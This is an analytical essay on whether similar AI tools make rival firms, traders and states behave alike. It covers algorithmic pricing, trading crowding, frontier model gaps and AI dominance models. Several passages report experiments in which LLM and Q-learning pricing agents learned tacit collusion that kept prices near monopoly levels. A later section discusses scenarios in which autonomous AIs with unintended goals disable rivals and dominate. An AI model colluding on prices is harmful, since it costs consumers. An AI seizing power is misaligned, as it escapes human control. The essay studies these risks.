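For most of the hypotheses that required many decisions, GPT-5.2's estimates varied less than people's. To measure a change over time, it usually fitted a straight line to the raw figures, while people split more evenly between that and two other methods. It hardly ever worked with daily figures, which many people used, and rarely removed extreme values. Three other OpenAI models made broadly similar choices.

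Other experiments found that agents often disagree. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI analysts built on four models tested hypotheses on three datasets, and separate attempts to test the same hypothesis often reached opposite conclusions.

 

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a similar test in which 150 Claude Code agents studied trading in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares. Their estimates differed too, but for some hypotheses a single decision about method explained nearly all of the variation, and agents that made the same decision got similar results. A large group of agents can therefore look varied even though its members use only a few common methods.

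These experiments used different models, tasks and instructions, so we can't tell which of these differences made the agents in one study more alike than those in another.

### How the measure can decide the result

Codex's analyses look as varied as people's if we count them, but much less varied if we compare them. The same problem would arise in measuring how varied companies' strategies are.

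Suppose we describe each of two supermarket chains by ten features. They share nine, such as car parks, bakeries and loyalty cards. For the tenth, one has the lowest prices in town and the other delivers at midnight. The chains share nine of eleven distinct features, an overlap of 0.82, although customers have different reasons for choosing each.

A year later, the second chain has given up midnight delivery to compete on price, and both chains have changed several minor features. They now share six of their ten features, including low prices, so their overlap has fallen to 6/14, or 0.43. By this measure they have become more different, even though they have just started a price war.

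A better measure would give more weight to differences that change how a rival should respond. Czarnecki and colleagues did something similar for games by grouping strategies according to which ones beat which. Doing this for companies is much harder because nobody has a table of what each strategy would earn against every other.

Whether strategies count as alike also depends on how much detail we record. Two chains that both follow the advice to stand out have the same strategy if we record only that aim, but perhaps different ones if we record what each chain did.

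Checklists can also miss some of the choices analysts make. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that when Bertran and colleagues sorted AI analysts' decisions using a fixed list, about a third of 1,120 items fit none of its categories. Huang and colleagues based their list on what human teams had done, so it might have missed choices that only an AI would make. But their finding doesn't depend entirely on the list, because the AI's estimates were also less spread out.

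Studies of writing show that AI can make individual pieces more original while making them less varied as a group. Lee (2026), in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까* ("Why Is AI-Assisted Writing All So Similar?"), describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser with 293 writers. Readers rated stories as 8.1% more novel when the writer could use up to five ideas from AI, but those stories were also more similar to one another than stories written without AI.

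Lee also reports on a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer, which combined 19 studies of people creating things with AI. It found that AI made their work more alike, by a small but statistically significant amount. This result may not carry over to competing companies, because most creative work doesn't involve a rival who gains by responding to it.

### What companies have actually done

Very few studies have examined whether rival companies' strategies become more alike after they adopt AI. Burtch describes large-scale field evidence on people's finished work as relatively limited. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) finds that earlier research on AI-written reviews provides little evidence about whether companies change their behaviour.

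The paper's results suggest that companies use AI to attack competitors through online reviews. The strongest effects came when new models were released, so companies may have responded more to the models' better writing than to lower costs. This supports the idea that new tools create new problems for rivals. But if every company attacks its competitors in the same way, their conduct will become more alike.

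Patents give some evidence in the other direction. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI and Productivity*, found that companies that installed AI products later patented more than companies that didn't. Their new patents were more original, and a larger share built on the company's existing technology. If each company builds further on its own technology, rivals may become less alike. However, originality is a property of each patent, so rivals could all produce original patents in the same new field.

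Another assumption of the homogenisation argument is that companies notice what their rivals are doing. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark* describes an experiment with roughly 3,000 Italian firms, which tested how firms respond when researchers correct their mistaken beliefs about competitors' use of advanced technology. A firm that doesn't know whether its rival uses AI is unlikely to know which strategy the AI recommended, but it could still arrive at the same strategy by asking a similar model the same question.

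## Prices and trading when rivals use similar AI, 2020 to 2026

A company may not know whether its rival uses AI, but it can usually see the rival's prices. Many sellers now leave pricing to software that tracks competitors and responds to them. Similar programs would match each other's discounts at once, which might make them compete harder or lead them to stop offering discounts.

### Why quick copying can keep prices high

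Suppose two petrol stations each make £1,000 a day when both charge a high price and £600 when both charge a low one. A station that cuts its price alone makes £1,400 a day until the other responds. If the other takes a week to respond, and both then charge the low price for a week before raising it again, the first station gains £2,800 in the first week and loses £2,800 in the second. If the rival's software responds the next morning, the first station gains only £400 before losing £2,800 over the following week, so it does better to leave its price alone.

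The homogenisation argument assumes that rivals quickly copy any advantage. In this example, quick copying removes the reason to seek the advantage. In what economists call tacit collusion, firms keep prices high without an agreement because each expects its rivals to retaliate if it cuts its prices. Competition law generally requires an agreement, so it may not cover tacit collusion.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would discover this by trial and error. Two programs sold similar products and chose among 15 prices in each round, remembering only the two prices from the round before. They used a method called Q-learning, which keeps a score for every price in every situation. With 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of past prices, each program had 3,375 scores. After each round it updated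 one of them:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α is the weight on new experience and δ is the weight on future profit. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they couldn't communicate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they earned more than 80% of the extra profit a monopoly would make over ordinary competition.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. When the starting price was 1.78, the other program cut its price by about 13% in the next round, however large the first cut had been. After most cuts, prices returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. More than 95% of the cuts lowered the long-run profit of the program that made them, typically by 3% or 4%. When the researchers removed the programs' memory or made them ignore the future, so that the threat of retaliation couldn't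 work, most of the extra profit disappeared.

The two programs were identical, but they charged the same steady price in only a little over a quarter of the sessions. In the others, they settled on different prices or cycled through several. Their full strategies also varied a lot between sessions, depending on what happened during learning. Identical software therefore led to similarly weak competition but not to identical strategies.

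Economists disagree about how often such programs learn to retaliate. Lee's review of this research in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites work suggesting that high prices can also arise because programs stop experimenting too soon. But Lee also reports some evidence from real markets. When two German petrol stations were each other's only local competitor, their margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

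### Chatbots that set prices

Few shops could afford to set bad prices for hundreds of thousands of rounds while a program learned. LLMs don't need this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. They told each copy to maximise long-run profit, but said nothing about colluding or about who ran the other firm. Each copy wrote plans that it could read in the next round.

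Prices ended up above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on the wording of the instructions. Instructions repeating that the model shouldn't do anything to undermine profit led to higher prices than instructions mentioning that a firm usually sells more when it charges less than its competitor. The first version also brought profits close to a monopoly's, although models given that version also answered, when the researchers asked, that undercutting raises sales.

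The models' written plans sometimes mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether such statements affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the games, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and asked for a price again. Prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about as much. These effects are modest, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars, so concern about price wars was probably one of several influences on prices.

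Both firms still charged more than the competitive price when their instructions differed. The firm whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less than its rival and earned more.

When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, prices were still above the competitive level. They averaged 1.79, compared with 1.47 under ordinary competition and 1.92 under a monopoly.

### Mixing models from different developers

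In those experiments, both firms used the same model. Lee, of Pusan National University, put four firms in a similar market and varied which models ran them. He used each developer's cheapest model, set to the least reasoning it allowed: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Each combination played 20 games of 200 rounds.

The table shows some of the results. The second column gives the firms' extra profit over ordinary competition as a share of the extra profit a monopoly would make. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05.

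| Models running the four firms | Share of monopoly's extra profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

Using different models didn't reliably make firms compete. Gemini and Claude colluded more successfully with each other than either did with copies of itself. The market with one of each model was close to competitive on average, and it was the only mixed market with clear signs of less collusion than the corresponding same-model markets. That result passes only one of Lee's two statistical tests after he adjusts for the number of comparisons.

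Opening prices strongly affected where prices settled. Every Gemini firm in the study opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models mostly stopped responding to rivals, so markets with two Gemini firms tended to settle at higher prices. But Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when it competed with either of them. In markets with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, a gap large enough to give the DeepSeek firms considerably more profit.

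The four models were not necessarily equally capable, though all cost little to use and did little reasoning. The GPT firms let their prices rise so high that they lost customers and earned less than they would have by competing. Lee's results are better evidence about how models' tendencies combine than about what happens when every firm has excellent AI.

### Firms that choose how much to produce

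A salmon farm mostly decides how many fish to raise and then sells them at the market price, as firms do in a Cournot market.

Suppose customers spend 100 in total whatever the price, so the price is 100 divided by the number of units on sale. Each unit costs 0.50 to make. In the Nash equilibrium, two firms make 50 units each, the price is 1 and each firm earns 25. If both make only 25 units, the price doubles and each earns 37.5. But either firm could raise its output to about 46 and earn 41.8, leaving its rival with 22.9. If each firm kept choosing the most profitable output given the other's last output, both would go from 25 units to 46 and then to almost 50, and the price would fall back to about 1.

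In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson used this price rule and also let firms invest to reduce their costs. GPT-4 ran the firms without knowing the rule. It found the equilibrium in all three runs against an opponent that always played the equilibrium or one that always made a best reply. When two copies of GPT-4 faced each other, they sometimes cut production to half the equilibrium level. Average prices in the nine runs ranged from 10% to more than 80% above equilibrium, and some prices more than doubled.

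The firms' investment decisions were close to the best available, so the researchers concluded that GPT-4 was holding back production deliberately. They suggest that it did so either to avoid retaliation or because it expected its rival to hold back too, but their results don't show which. The price rule also makes restraint unusually profitable, because customers spend the same total however little the firms produce. Cutting output together therefore reduces costs without reducing revenue.

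In a larger market, GPT-4 ran all five firms, which had shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. The four larger firms produced less than their equilibrium amounts, while the smallest produced more and earned over twice its equilibrium profit. Its extra output was too small to lower the price much. A difference in position was enough to make the same model choose different strategies, which supports the second premise of the argument for variety.

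Deshpande and Jacobson then replaced the largest firm with a program that always made the best reply to its rivals' last output. Prices, which had been 12% to 32% above equilibrium, moved closer to it. When they replaced the two largest firms, prices were almost at equilibrium, and the smallest firm no longer produced much more than its equilibrium amount. The two programs followed the same rule and competed hard, so what firms share can matter more than how similar they are.

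The researchers present this as a possible form of regulation. It would be hard to apply, because their best-reply programs relied on the exact formula linking output to price, which no real firm or regulator knows. The researchers also ran each version of the five-firm market only three times.

Firms can also collude by becoming different. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models could each sell several products, but divided the products between them without communicating. Lee explains that each firm withdrew from the product its rival could make more cheaply. A researcher who measured only how much the firms' strategies differed would miss that they had stopped competing with each other.

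### What happens when traders find the same signal

Traders gain from similarity less often than shops do. A trading signal is a pattern that helps predict a price, and trading on it tends to remove the profit it offers. Suppose a signal correctly predicts that a $100 share will be worth $110 next week. Each trader who spots it buys 1,000 shares, which raises the price everyone pays by $1.

| Traders who buy | Price paid | Profit for each | Profit for all |
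|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $101 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| 5 | $105 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| 8 | $108 | $2,000 | $16,000 |
| 10 | $110 | $0 | $0 |

In a crowded trade like this one, the signal is as accurate for ten traders as for one, but it no longer makes money. If finding it costs each trader $2,000 in research, the eighth only breaks even, and a ninth would do better to look for something else. As in the minority game, traders do best when few others have made the same choice.

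The ten traders could still make money by buying fewer shares. If each bought 500, the price would rise to only $105 and each would earn $2,500. Any one of them could then earn $4,500 by buying 1,000 instead, so they face the same temptation as the two salmon farms.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found, according to Fish and colleagues, that speculators using Q-learning can sustain profits above the competitive level. If this happens in real markets, similar AI could protect trading profits instead of destroying them. The effect would probably be strongest for signals that only a few traders know about, because each additional trader has a reason to buy more than its share.

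### Whether AI will make trading profits vanish

*AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, by Meng and Chen, predicts that crowding will win. Investors call the profit from a signal, beyond a fair reward for risk, alpha. The paper measures how long it lasts by its half-life, the time it takes to fall by half:

half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

In this formula, θ is the rate at which the signal would fade without AI traders, and δ is the extra rate they add. The extra rate rises with the number of institutions using AI, how aggressively they trade and how closely their signals match.

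Without AI, a natural decay rate (θ) of 0.012 a month gives a half-life of about 58 months. Meng and Chen put the current half-life at 18 months, which requires AI to add about 0.027 a month (δ) to the decay rate, more than twice the natural rate. If the AI systems' signals agreed half as closely and nothing else changed, the half-life would be about 27 months.

In the model, AI adds nothing to the decay if the systems' errors are unrelated. This seems to overstate how much variety helps. In the example above, ten traders with different systems could all correctly predict that the share will be worth $110, and their purchases would still use up the profit. Equal capability can cause crowding even without shared mistakes when there is one right answer and limited room to profit from it.

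The model also predicts that as one signal becomes unprofitable, traders move to the remaining signals, which then become unprofitable faster. Each institution keeps spending on better AI because it would fall behind if it stopped, but eventually the gains only cover the costs. Meng and Chen call this a Red Queen equilibrium.

Meng and Chen argue that traders may not escape crowded signals by looking for new ones, because useful data are limited and most institutions can buy the same data. They also point to managers' career worries and the speed at which AI copies published signals.

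This reply is a good reason to doubt that a new signal will stay profitable for long, but it doesn't show that traders will stop finding new ones. The model assumes that new mispricings keep appearing, for example when tax rules lead people to sell at year-end. Meng and Chen accept that some profits may survive in private markets, emerging economies and strategies that depend on deep knowledge of particular institutions. Traders could therefore keep changing their strategies but earn little from doing so.

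Most of the paper's numbers come from simulations. It reports that institutions' portfolios became 42% more similar between 2013 and 2024, but these are artificial portfolios adjusted to resemble 99.5 million real holdings. The fall in the typical quantitative fund's alpha from 3.6% to 1.0% a year is also simulated. The 18-month half-life is an input, taken from an estimate of how quickly recent strategies faded, and the researchers worked backwards from it to calculate the effect of AI.

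Meng and Chen measured how often companies' filings mention AI. Mentions grew more than fiftyfold from 2013 to 2024, and all of the 50 largest institutions now mention it, compared with about a quarter in 2016. However, an institution can mention AI without relying on it, and cheap index funds could also make portfolios more alike. Meng and Chen acknowledge that they haven't established that AI is the cause.

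### When everyone sells at once

Suppose ten funds each use a model that fails badly on one day in a hundred. Between them, the funds will average one failure every ten days, whether or not they use the same model. But if the models are copies of one another, all ten will fail together on one day in a hundred, which would practically never happen if they failed independently.

Crowded trades make such failures worse. In the earlier example, each purchase of 1,000 shares raised the price by $1. If each sale of 1,000 shares lowers it by $1, ten funds selling together lower it by $10, even if the company is doing well. The fall may then lead other funds' software to sell. Economists call investors moving in the same direction herding, whether they are copying one another or responding to the same information.

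Something similar happened before modern AI, on 6 May 2010, when a mutual fund's program began selling about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to the S&P 500. Many high-speed trading firms that normally bought from sellers withdrew at the same time, and the contracts fell about 5% in five minutes before partly recovering. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* roughly estimates that the fall was 1.6 times as large as the underlying news and selling justified, but nobody can observe how far prices should have fallen.

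Regulators worry about both collusion and herding. On prices, Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Fish and colleagues report that Gary Gensler, as chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, pointed to the risk that trading algorithms might learn to cooperate at other investors' expense. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* cites a 2024 assessment of AI by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, among work that emphasises extreme losses and the links through which they spread.

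A regulator could make the problem worse by requiring every bank to use the same approved risk model, because all the banks might then try to sell the same assets on the same day. That requirement would be an example of the coercive pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described. Meng and Chen suggest taxing trades that closely match other institutions' trades, or requiring firms to practise working without AI. Such a tax could also discourage useful trades, because institutions that spot the same mispricing help to correct it when they trade on it.

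### When similarity softens competition and when it sharpens it

Similar tools are most likely to weaken competition when a few firms compete repeatedly, can see one another's prices and can respond to a discount before it wins many customers. Calvano and colleagues found that collusion weakened as they added competitors, although it was still substantial with three or four. Petrol stations and online shops often meet these conditions, but a builder bidding for a single large contract doesn't, because a rival that loses the contract can't win it back by retaliating.

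Competition is likely to be more intense when many actors pursue the same limited opportunity and whoever acts first takes most of the gain. Traders' orders are also harder to trace than a shop's prices, so a trader who stops cooperating with rivals may escape retaliation. Better AI could change this by identifying who is behind a pattern of orders. It might also detect secret discounts in industries where firms now negotiate prices privately, which would make tacit collusion possible in more markets.

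Rivals fail at the same time when they depend on the same model or data, or need to sell the same assets quickly, even if they compete hard otherwise. For example, two supermarket chains with similar software could keep the price of milk high all year, then both run out because neither program had forecast a snowstorm.

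## What equal tools would mean for rival states and AI developers, 2025 and 2026

If two nuclear powers' AIs both mistake a test launch for an attack, the results could be far worse than the shortages that follow when two supermarkets' programs both fail to forecast a snowstorm. How likely rival powers are to share mistakes like this, or to grow alike in other ways, depends partly on how equal their AI is now.

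### How close the leading models are

The best American models score nearly the same on general tests. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Epoch AI first gave GPT-6 Astra 166 before raising it to 169, so a three-point gap is no bigger than its own revisions. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top places, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

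Models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A state that wanted to break codes might choose a different model from one that wanted to rewrite its air-defence software.

Open-weight models are further behind. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with enough computers can run the models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.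 Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights a month earlier, and it will grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the real gap between developers could be longer.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the best Chinese models only about 3% behind their American rivals. Percentages like this are hard to interpret because similar gaps on different indexes can correspond to different lags in time. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 8% below the leader and three months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October, was 6% below the leaders on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability but six to seven months behind.

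Hacking ability matters a great deal to rival states, and some tests show a much wider gap there. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, jointly evaluated the earlier Kimi K3. It scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's (2026) *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the American models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none.

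But AISI had also found that the gap between open and closed models shrank this year, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. These findings are compatible because AISI tests individual hacking skills separately from long attacks on simulated networks, and a model can nearly catch up in one while trailing badly in the other.

### Copying a model and holding one back

One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It costs less than repeating the research behind the stronger model, but it can only pass on what those answers contain. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at hacking. If commercial models refuse most requests to attack a computer, their answers would include few attacks for another model to learn from.

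Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can also make rivals' systems more alike. Two developers that reach the same ability through separate research may end up with quite different models, but if one distills the other's model, its own will probably pick up some of the same habits and errors.

A developer can prevent this kind of copying by not selling its best model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up over earlier models. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, to use for securing their software. Six months later, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, still below Mythos Preview's 165.

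Anthropic did something similar in November. According to *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026), it released Claude Fable 5.2 to all paying customers but kept Mythos 5.2, a twin without the same safeguards, for vetted groups. A government agency with Mythos and a foreign rival with Fable would have equally intelligent tools, but only the agency could use its tool for every job.

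### Why the same model can be an unequal tool

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. It argued that this would matter less than it seemed, because the United States owned far more AI chips, and better ones.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much heat the buildings could remove, and therefore how much electricity the computers could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably there. They estimate that the site has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

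Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Huawei's Horinger site in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

Figures beyond this one pair of sites also suggest that China has less computing power than the United States. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Each performs about 76% as well as an H100, so together they equal roughly 690,000 H100s, or about 60% of Colossus 2. This total excludes Huawei's other chips and any foreign chips in Chinese data centres. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

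Within four days of releasing Kimi K3 in July, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them, according to Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*.

Suppose two states have the same model and want to break into the same well-defended network. Each copy of the model can make one attempt a day, with an independent 5% chance of success. A state that can run ten copies has a 40% chance of getting in on the first day, while a state with 14 times the computing power can run 140 copies and has a 99.9% chance. The gap would vanish if one copy could always get in, so computing power matters most for hard problems where extra attempts help.

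Unequal numbers of copies can also keep strategies different. The state with 140 copies can look for weaknesses everywhere at once, while the state with ten may do better to guard its most important systems and prepare a single surprise. The weaker side has little reason to imitate a plan that depends on greater resources, as in the wars between strong and weak armies that Arreguín-Toft studied.

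The leading tools of late 2026 are therefore close in general ability, but they differ in some skills, in who may use them and in how many copies each side can run. The rest of this debate is about what would happen if those gaps closed.

Rival powers can differ in what they want, in how developers built and trained their AI systems, and in their strategies. They can become alike in one of these ways and still differ in the others. For instance, two states might use copies of the same model to pursue opposite aims, or unrelated AI systems might advise two states to build the same missile.

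### Whether equality protects defenders

It seems natural that two powers with equal AI would be safe from each other. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show why this isn't so. They consider powerful AIs that act on their own and might try to eliminate their rivals. An attack, in their model, is anything that permanently removes another actor's power unless that actor has already put a defence in place. Three lengths of time determine the result:

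- attack time, which is how long the attacker needs to plan and carry out its attack
- defence time, which is how long the defender needs to prepare
- lag, which is how far the defender's development is behind the attacker's

The attacker wins if

attack time < lag + defence time

This formula doesn't include the time AIs take to develop. If every AI takes a year longer to become dangerous, the attack and the defence both come a year later.

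The table gives some examples in which an attack takes ten days.

| Lag | Defence time | Defence ready on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 6 days | day 6 | Defender survives |
| 3 days | 6 days | day 9 | Defender survives |
| 5 days | 6 days | day 11 | Attacker wins |
| 0 days | 14 days | day 14 | Attacker wins |

In the last row, the two sides are exactly equal and the defender still loses, because defending takes longer than attacking. Either side could be the attacker, so equal tools leave both vulnerable and give each a reason to strike first.

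Faster AI can also make a harmless lag dangerous. In the second row, the defender survives with a day to spare. If better AI made both attack and defence ten times as fast but left the defender three days behind, the attack would take one day and the defence wouldn't be ready until 3.6 days had passed. The defender would no longer survive, even though neither side had gained an advantage in skill.

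Nobody knows these times in advance, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat them as random quantities. Suppose there is no lag, attacks take ten days on average with a standard deviation of three, and defences take six days on average with a standard deviation of two. The defence is then ready four days sooner on average, and the standard deviation of that difference is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6 days. If both times follow a bell curve, the defence still comes too late about 13% of the time.

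One AI is far more likely to become dominant if its rivals lag by months and attacks take days. Using illustrative probabilities for that case, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate at least a 92% chance that one AI ends up dominant. In their model, the three-month lag Raschka describes would let the leader permanently disable its rival unless attacks took more than three months. But Raschka was comparing models on sale, and none of those can permanently disable a rival state.

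The model also leaves out retaliation. A state with nuclear submarines at sea can still threaten an attacker after losing every computer it owns, so a successful cyberattack would not necessarily leave it powerless. The model's result applies best where one attack would be decisive, or where AI has made it possible to prevent retaliation.

### When the same AI helps the defender

Whether defending takes longer than attacking depends on the kind of attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research suggesting that hackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, but defenders may have it when both invest a lot. Suppose a network has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. There is only a 1% chance that the flaw the defender fixes is the one the attacker found. The defender has to find nearly all the flaws before it is likely to be safe.

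That calculation assumes that the two sides search independently. If both use the same AI with the same instructions, they may find the same flaws in roughly the same order. A defender that searches for as long as the attacker and finishes each repair first would then have fixed every flaw the attacker knows about. Similar systems would protect the defender better than equally capable but different ones.

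This protection fails if the attacker can run 14 times as many copies, because the attacker will then get further down the list. It also fails if the attacker obtains a model that finds other flaws. A defender with the most popular AI is therefore safest from opponents who use the same AI and have no more computing power.

Releasing a model to defenders first has a similar effect to a negative lag. In the last row of the table, a defence takes four days longer than an attack. If defenders get the model five days before anyone else, they finish a day before the attack is ready. This is the reasoning behind restricted releases such as that of Claude Mythos Preview. Defenders gain nothing, though, if they don't use the time to repair their software. A government that gets early access for defence also gets the means to attack.

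### When a small lead grows

If two developers have nearly equal AI, a few weeks' lead might be irrelevant or decisive, depending mostly on how much AI can improve itself in that time.

If two rivals' AIs double in ability at the same steady rate, but one started three months earlier, the leader is always ahead by the same factor, which depends on the doubling time.

| Time for ability to double | How far ahead a three-month lead puts the leader |
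|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 week | about 8,000 times |

The lead shrinks if progress gets harder. If ability grows by the same amount each month instead of doubling, the leader is a third ahead after a year but only about 5% ahead after five years. The lead widens if more capable AIs improve themselves at a faster percentage rate. Suppose ability is proportional to 1/(24 − *t*), where *t* is the number of months since the leader began. The leader is then 1.25 times as able as its rival after 12 months, twice as able after 21 and four times as able after 23.

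Nobody knows which pattern self-improving AI would follow. Training time and hardware would slow every developer, however capable its AI. If training a new model takes three months, a three-month lead is only one generation of models. Building data centres and making chips take months or years, so a leader may have to wait for hardware before it can use what its AI has discovered.

A leader must also turn better AI into power before its rivals catch up. Sabotaging a rival's computers might take days, but winning elections or buying up an industry would usually take years. A leader only three months ahead would have little use for the slower methods.

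Other powers can also join forces. If a leader has 30% of the world's military strength and four rivals have 17.5% each, it could probably defeat any one of them but not all four together. The rivals have to trust one another and form a coalition before the leader defeats them one by one. If the coalition forms, it also keeps strategies different, because the leader tries to divide its rivals while they try to stay united.

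The value of a lead also affects how careful developers are. Suppose two equally able developers are racing, each with a 50% chance of finishing first. If only one skips safety testing, its chance rises to 70%, but it also has a 10% chance of an accident that wipes out its own gains.

If the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing, a developer that skips testing while its rival tests expects 0.9 × 70 = 63, instead of the 50 it would expect if both tested. If its rival skips, it expects 30 by testing and 0.9 × 50 = 45 by skipping. Each developer does better by skipping whether or not the other tests, so both skip and expect 45.

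Suppose the lead matters less, so that the winner gets 60 and the loser 40. Skipping alone brings in 0.9 × (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40), or 48.6, which is less than the 50 each developer gets if both test. If the rival skips, testing brings in 46 and skipping only 45. Both developers therefore test. In each race the two developers choose the same strategy, but it is reckless in the first and careful in this one.

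Close races can therefore be better or worse for safety. They push developers to cut corners when winning is worth far more than losing, but they also make it less likely that the winner can use its lead to dominate everyone else.

### When every power's AI has the same flaw

Suppose five nuclear powers use AI to interpret warnings of an attack, and each AI has a 10% chance of misreading a particular kind of false alarm. The systems might fail independently, or they might all share the same flaw.

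| | Independent systems | Systems with the same flaw |
|---|---|---|
| At least one power misreads the alarm | 41% | 10% |
| All five misread it | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |

Whether different AI systems make the world safer depends on whether each power can act alone. If one mistaken launch would start a war, identical systems are safer, since five different systems create five chances for a mistake. Independent systems are far safer if a mistaken power can do no harm unless all the others agree with it.

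A single state can reduce the risk of a mistaken launch by requiring several different AIs to approve any launch. If their mistakes are independent, they are unlikely to all make the same one. But AIs from different companies may be too similar for this to work. Kim and colleagues found that capable models share many errors, and in Payne's simulated nuclear crises, none of the three companies' models ever chose to accommodate its opponent.

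The same arithmetic applies to AIs with goals their developers never intended. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new powerful AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If many survive, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and people may be able to bargain as part of a coalition, as small states do. They conclude that several powers are probably safer than one, although people could become casualties of a long war between AIs.

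This argument holds only if the AIs' values are independent. If each AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 independent AIs does. If developers all used the same methods and so produced the same goals, as Hubinger expected, the chance would stay at 10% however many AIs there were, and having 20 powers instead of one would add no safety.

How rivals became equal therefore matters. If 20 states run the same free open-weight model, they have equal tools and share any flaws it has. Their enemies can also download the model and practise against it as long as they like, as other programs did with the Go program KataGo until they learned to beat it. States that build their own models are less exposed to this danger, but few can afford to build them.

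### Whether similar AIs agree more easily

Similar AIs might make wars less likely by helping rivals agree on who would win. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each 10. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects to gain 70 − 10 = 60 by fighting. No division of the territory gives them both 60, so they may fight.

Now suppose both states consult AIs that correctly estimate each side's chance of winning at 50%. Each state expects 40 from a war, so both would do better with any deal that gives each more than 40. A deal is also possible when one state is stronger. If both AIs gave one state an 80% chance, it would expect 70 from a war and the other would expect 10, so an 80–20 split would still be better for both.

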